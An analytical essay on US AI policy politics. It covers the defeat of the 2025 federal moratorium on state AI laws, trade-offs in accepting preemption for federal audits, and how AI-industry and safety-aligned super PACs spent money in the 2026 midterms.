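For a group concerned with existential risk, what a federal law contains matters more than whether the states or the federal government regulate AI. The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in return for the loss of state laws, so the decision to oppose it was easy. The FRONTIER Act is harder to judge because it would add a federal audit requirement for companies that now face one only in Illinois.

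### Who stopped the moratorium

The moratorium had a fair chance until the night before the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The administration favoured it, and in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues, defenders of existing policy kept it only 29 percent of the time when the administration wanted a change. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, but she withdrew her support on 30 June. Republicans had 53 senators and could expect no help from Democrats, so they could lose only three. Once the compromise collapsed, nobody gained by defending the clause, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

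The opponents had little in common. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress, largely to protect their states' powers. Children's groups feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Blackburn represented a state with a large music industry and a law against AI copies of singers' voices. Populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley distrusted the companies. The safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted states to remain free to regulate the most dangerous models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*.

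Safety groups probably did not decide the result. The governors and attorneys general would have objected without them, and Blackburn's stated reasons concerned children, artists and conservatives, not catastrophe. The groups may have helped more at the start by telling legislators and governors about the clause, although others were doing so too. The clause was a small part of a bill of about a thousand pages, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it was there.

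One could guess that safety groups raised the chance of removing the moratorium by five points, from 80 to 85 percent. Even that could have justified their spending, because the stakes were high and a coalition that included governors needed little of their money. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law all came after the vote. A national moratorium might have prevented them, though a rich state could have given up the broadband grants and kept its law. This guess would be easier to improve than most, because someone could ask former staff of the undecided Republican senators which groups they heard from, and when.

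### What to accept in exchange for preemption

AI companies want preemption more than almost anything else from Congress, so advocates can ask for a lot in return. Floor preemption, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws, would be better for safety if it passed. But it would give companies much less of what they want, so they would have less reason to support the bill.

Suppose that current state laws would reduce risk by 0.04 percentage points over three years, and that there is a 25 percent chance that states will strengthen them enough to raise the reduction to 0.12 points. Without a federal law, the expected reduction is (0.75 × 0.04) + (0.25 × 0.12), or 0.06 points. These figures and those in the table are invented.

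| Federal bill | Risk removed if it passes | Gain over state laws alone | Chance of passing | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, with state laws blocked | 0.08 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.004 |
| Audits, with stricter state laws allowed | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.004 |

On these figures, the two bills are equally good. A group that thinks a floor would cut the bill's chance of passing by more than half should accept some preemption. If the audits are so weak that the first bill removes less than 0.06 points, the group should oppose that bill.

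The bill's chance of passing depends heavily on Republicans. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override. In that situation, a time limit on preemption may be a better compromise than weaker audits, because a limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Advocates could ask for a limit of one year instead of three.

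### Two networks with AI money

The companies also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light national rules, began in August 2025. By 29 October 2026 it had received $125.79 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish critics.

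Public First formed in response, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It supports stricter rules and consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and super PACs for each party. Scripps News reports that the nonprofit raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, points out that Anthropic does not allow the group to spend the company's gifts on elections. Those gifts can still help its election spending indirectly, because the group can use them to pay for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on candidates.

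Neither network relied on voters' opinions of AI to promote its candidates. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes Leading the Future's plan to campaign on issues voters already cared about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement in Utah praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while one in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Winning with such advertisements is poor evidence that voters favour any particular AI policy.

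The published totals for the two networks seem inconsistent because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries, from federal filings |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future's spending on primaries |

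The first two figures come from NDTV Profit, the third from Sledge, and the last from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch. Subtracting the last figure from the third leaves about $23 million that Public First spent on primaries, $40 million less than its own total. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections, so Public First's total may include running costs, advertisements about issues, and transfers to other groups, such as $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

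Spending totals can also double-count transfers between committees. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* reports that by mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding the main committee's payments to those committees' advertising would count most of the money twice.

### Why the win rates mislead

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59 percent). Leading the Future had won with 41 of its 48 (85 percent) when two of its races were still uncalled. One of those, the Mississippi Senate race, seems to have been settled by 1 December, since the two parties' Senate totals then added up to 100, but no revised count for Leading the Future appears to have been published. Its final total must be between 41 and 43 wins, or 85 to 90 percent.

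These percentages could differ even if the two networks had done equally well in the races where money could matter. In this invented breakdown, each network wins five of its twelve close races.

| | Safe seats won | Close races won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 36 of 36 | 5 of 12 | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | 5 of 5 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 17 |

The real breakdown may be different, but Leading the Future did support many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The AI totals need to be sorted by how competitive each race was, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) does for Fairshake. Fairshake reported winning 86 of its 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive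 ones, and that about half its money had gone to losing candidates.

Money spent on a safe seat is not always wasted, because the primary can be close even when the November election is not. Public First put more than $1.6 million behind Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI and narrowly survived a primary challenge. But both sides' primary records also looked excellent. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, by the summer 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First had lost only one of its 11 races. Both groups could claim success despite their opposite aims, partly because they mostly chose different races and backed likely winners.

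The national result also hurt any group that had backed Republicans, because Democrats gained seats in places that had long been Republican. Public First had backed several Republicans who lost. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. A group gains little from a win if both candidates would have voted the same way on AI, so it should compare the winner with the opponent.

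### What political scientists have found

Candidates who spend more tend to win more often, but donors also prefer likely winners. To separate the two effects, the economist Steven Levitt compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once (*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, 1994). Each candidate's appeal should be roughly the same each time, so changes in spending between the races are a better test of whether money affects the result. He found that spending had an extremely small effect, regardless of which candidate spent the money.

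Kalla and Broockman reached a similar conclusion about persuasion in a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, most of them on letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. In general elections, the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. Most voters already prefer a party, and a few more messages seldom change that. Contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't use party labels to choose.

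Television seems to do somewhat more. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. Advertising moved votes in every kind of election they studied, but much more in races for lower offices than for president. But the effects fade quickly. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded one candidate to let them choose at random where and when some of his advertisements ran. His support rose sharply, then most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

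The best evidence on outside groups comes from the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision (2010), which struck down bans on independent election spending by companies and unions. About half the states had such bans. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared those states with the others and estimated that the decision raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. State house candidates are mostly unknown, so money may have more effect in their races than in Senate races where the candidates are famous.

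This research suggests that money is best spent in primaries, on little-known candidates and near the vote. But it covers only votes, and Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that an interest group can gain a lot by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to spend the money, so its visible spending understates its influence. This is plausible but hard to test, because a politician who drops a bill out of fear will seldom admit it.

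### New York's 12th district

The Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June 2026 attracted more AI money than any other race. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decided the election. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran on AI safety. Leading the Future made him its main target. It attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts, and said little about AI. He lost to Micah Lasher, who won about 39 percent of the vote to his 35.

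NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending for Bores at $15 million and Leading the Future's against him at $8 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* breaks the money down further:

- more than $13 million for Bores from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network;
- $3.3 million for him from a group that the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen paid for;
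- $2.5 million for him from DREAM NYC, which AI workers and people linked to effective altruism supported;
- more than $8 million against him from Leading the Future;
- at least $10 million for Lasher from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks in this race fits Transformer's $13 million better than the later $15 million. The extra $2 million may be spending that Public First counts but did not have to report as supporting a candidate. Figures in other articles are lower mostly because the articles were published earlier. Common Dreams, for example, gave $5.7 million for Leading the Future's attacks before the campaign was over.

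Outside groups and donors spent about $19 million for Bores and at least $18 million against him or for Lasher, including Bloomberg's money. Research on evenly funded contests gives little reason to expect either side's money to decide the result. The race therefore doesn't prove that money for AI safety candidates is useless, even though Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

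Lasher also started with advantages that money could not easily remove. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Hochul endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10 percent for Bores and 61 percent for Lasher. On the eve of the vote they were 31 and 68 percent. Part of Bores's rise came from other candidates fading, but his share of the two men's combined odds also rose, from about 14 percent to 31. He gained in the polls too, trailing by nine points in April and by four or less in May.

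If the $19 million caused the whole 17-point rise, each percentage point cost about $1.1 million, for one House seat out of 435. The true cost was probably higher, because Leading the Future's attacks also brought Bores a lot of friendly press coverage. The imagined campaign for a DNA screening law, at $1 million for 2.6 points, would have cost about $400,000 per point. Both estimates are shaky, but only a large error would make Bores the cheaper option. The candidates also differed less on policy than the spending suggests, since Lasher supported a national halt to building data centres and said he would not take his cues from either AI company.

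A better argument for the spending is that it protected legislators who weren't on the ballot. If one super PAC ended the career of a state AI law's author and nobody defended him, others might decide that such laws were too dangerous to write. Brockman later dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the Democratic donor Ron Conway said he would not give to it again. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, won House seats in November with Public First's help. The deterrent therefore seems to have failed, although the public's growing dislike of AI may explain this better than Public First's money. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

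### Comparing the two fights

Preventing the moratorium was probably more important than any single election. The moratorium would have affected every state for ten years, whereas even a very good member of Congress has one vote and a few chances to write legislation. Together, elections could still matter a great deal. The new majority will decide whether the FRONTIER Act gets a hearing, and members such as Wiener may write the text. But Democrats made such large gains that they would have won that majority without Public First, so the group can take credit only for which particular people won and how well they understand AI.

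A small group also had a better chance of changing the result in the preemption fight, because a handful of Republican senators could block the moratorium and any group could try to give them a reason to. In the elections, $1 million from one group would have been one-nineteenth of the spending for Bores. The same money might have done more in a cheaper primary like Foushee's, if spent before other donors arrived. But few groups know enough about local politics to find such a race, and charities are legally barred from supporting candidates.

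The two fights need different preparation because their timing differs. Election dates are known years ahead, so a group can choose races early and save its advertising for the last weeks. Preemption can appear in any large bill that Congress has to pass, sometimes days before the vote, so a group that wants to keep state laws needs somebody who reads those bills and already knows which governors and senators to call. That might take one or two salaries. By comparison, the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would have covered the Center for AI Policy's minimum budget for about nine years, though donors who will pay for an election may not pay for lobbyists.

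The money also affected how people saw the cause. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) reports that Leading the Future accused Anthropic and its investors of trying to buy Bores a seat. The independent researcher Molly White told WYSU (2026) that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from a group that wants less money in politics, lists Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders among the donors who gave AI political groups over $180 million. An official who hears an extinction warning from a group funded by Anthropic can reasonably wonder whether the company wants rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, but so did governors, parents and musicians, so the same suspicion had much less force there.

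Public First tried to avoid tying AI safety to one party. It has a Republican co-founder and supported candidates from both parties, including Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. But its Republican super PAC had less than $315,000 left in the middle of the year, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the best-known winners Public First supported are Democrats. Leading the Future's spokesman, who has an interest in making regulation look difficult, correctly noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group deciding where to spend its next $1 million could reasonably put it into Republican primaries in safe seats, or into Republican state legislators like Fiefia, who unseated a state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the vote after the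 White House opposed his bill.
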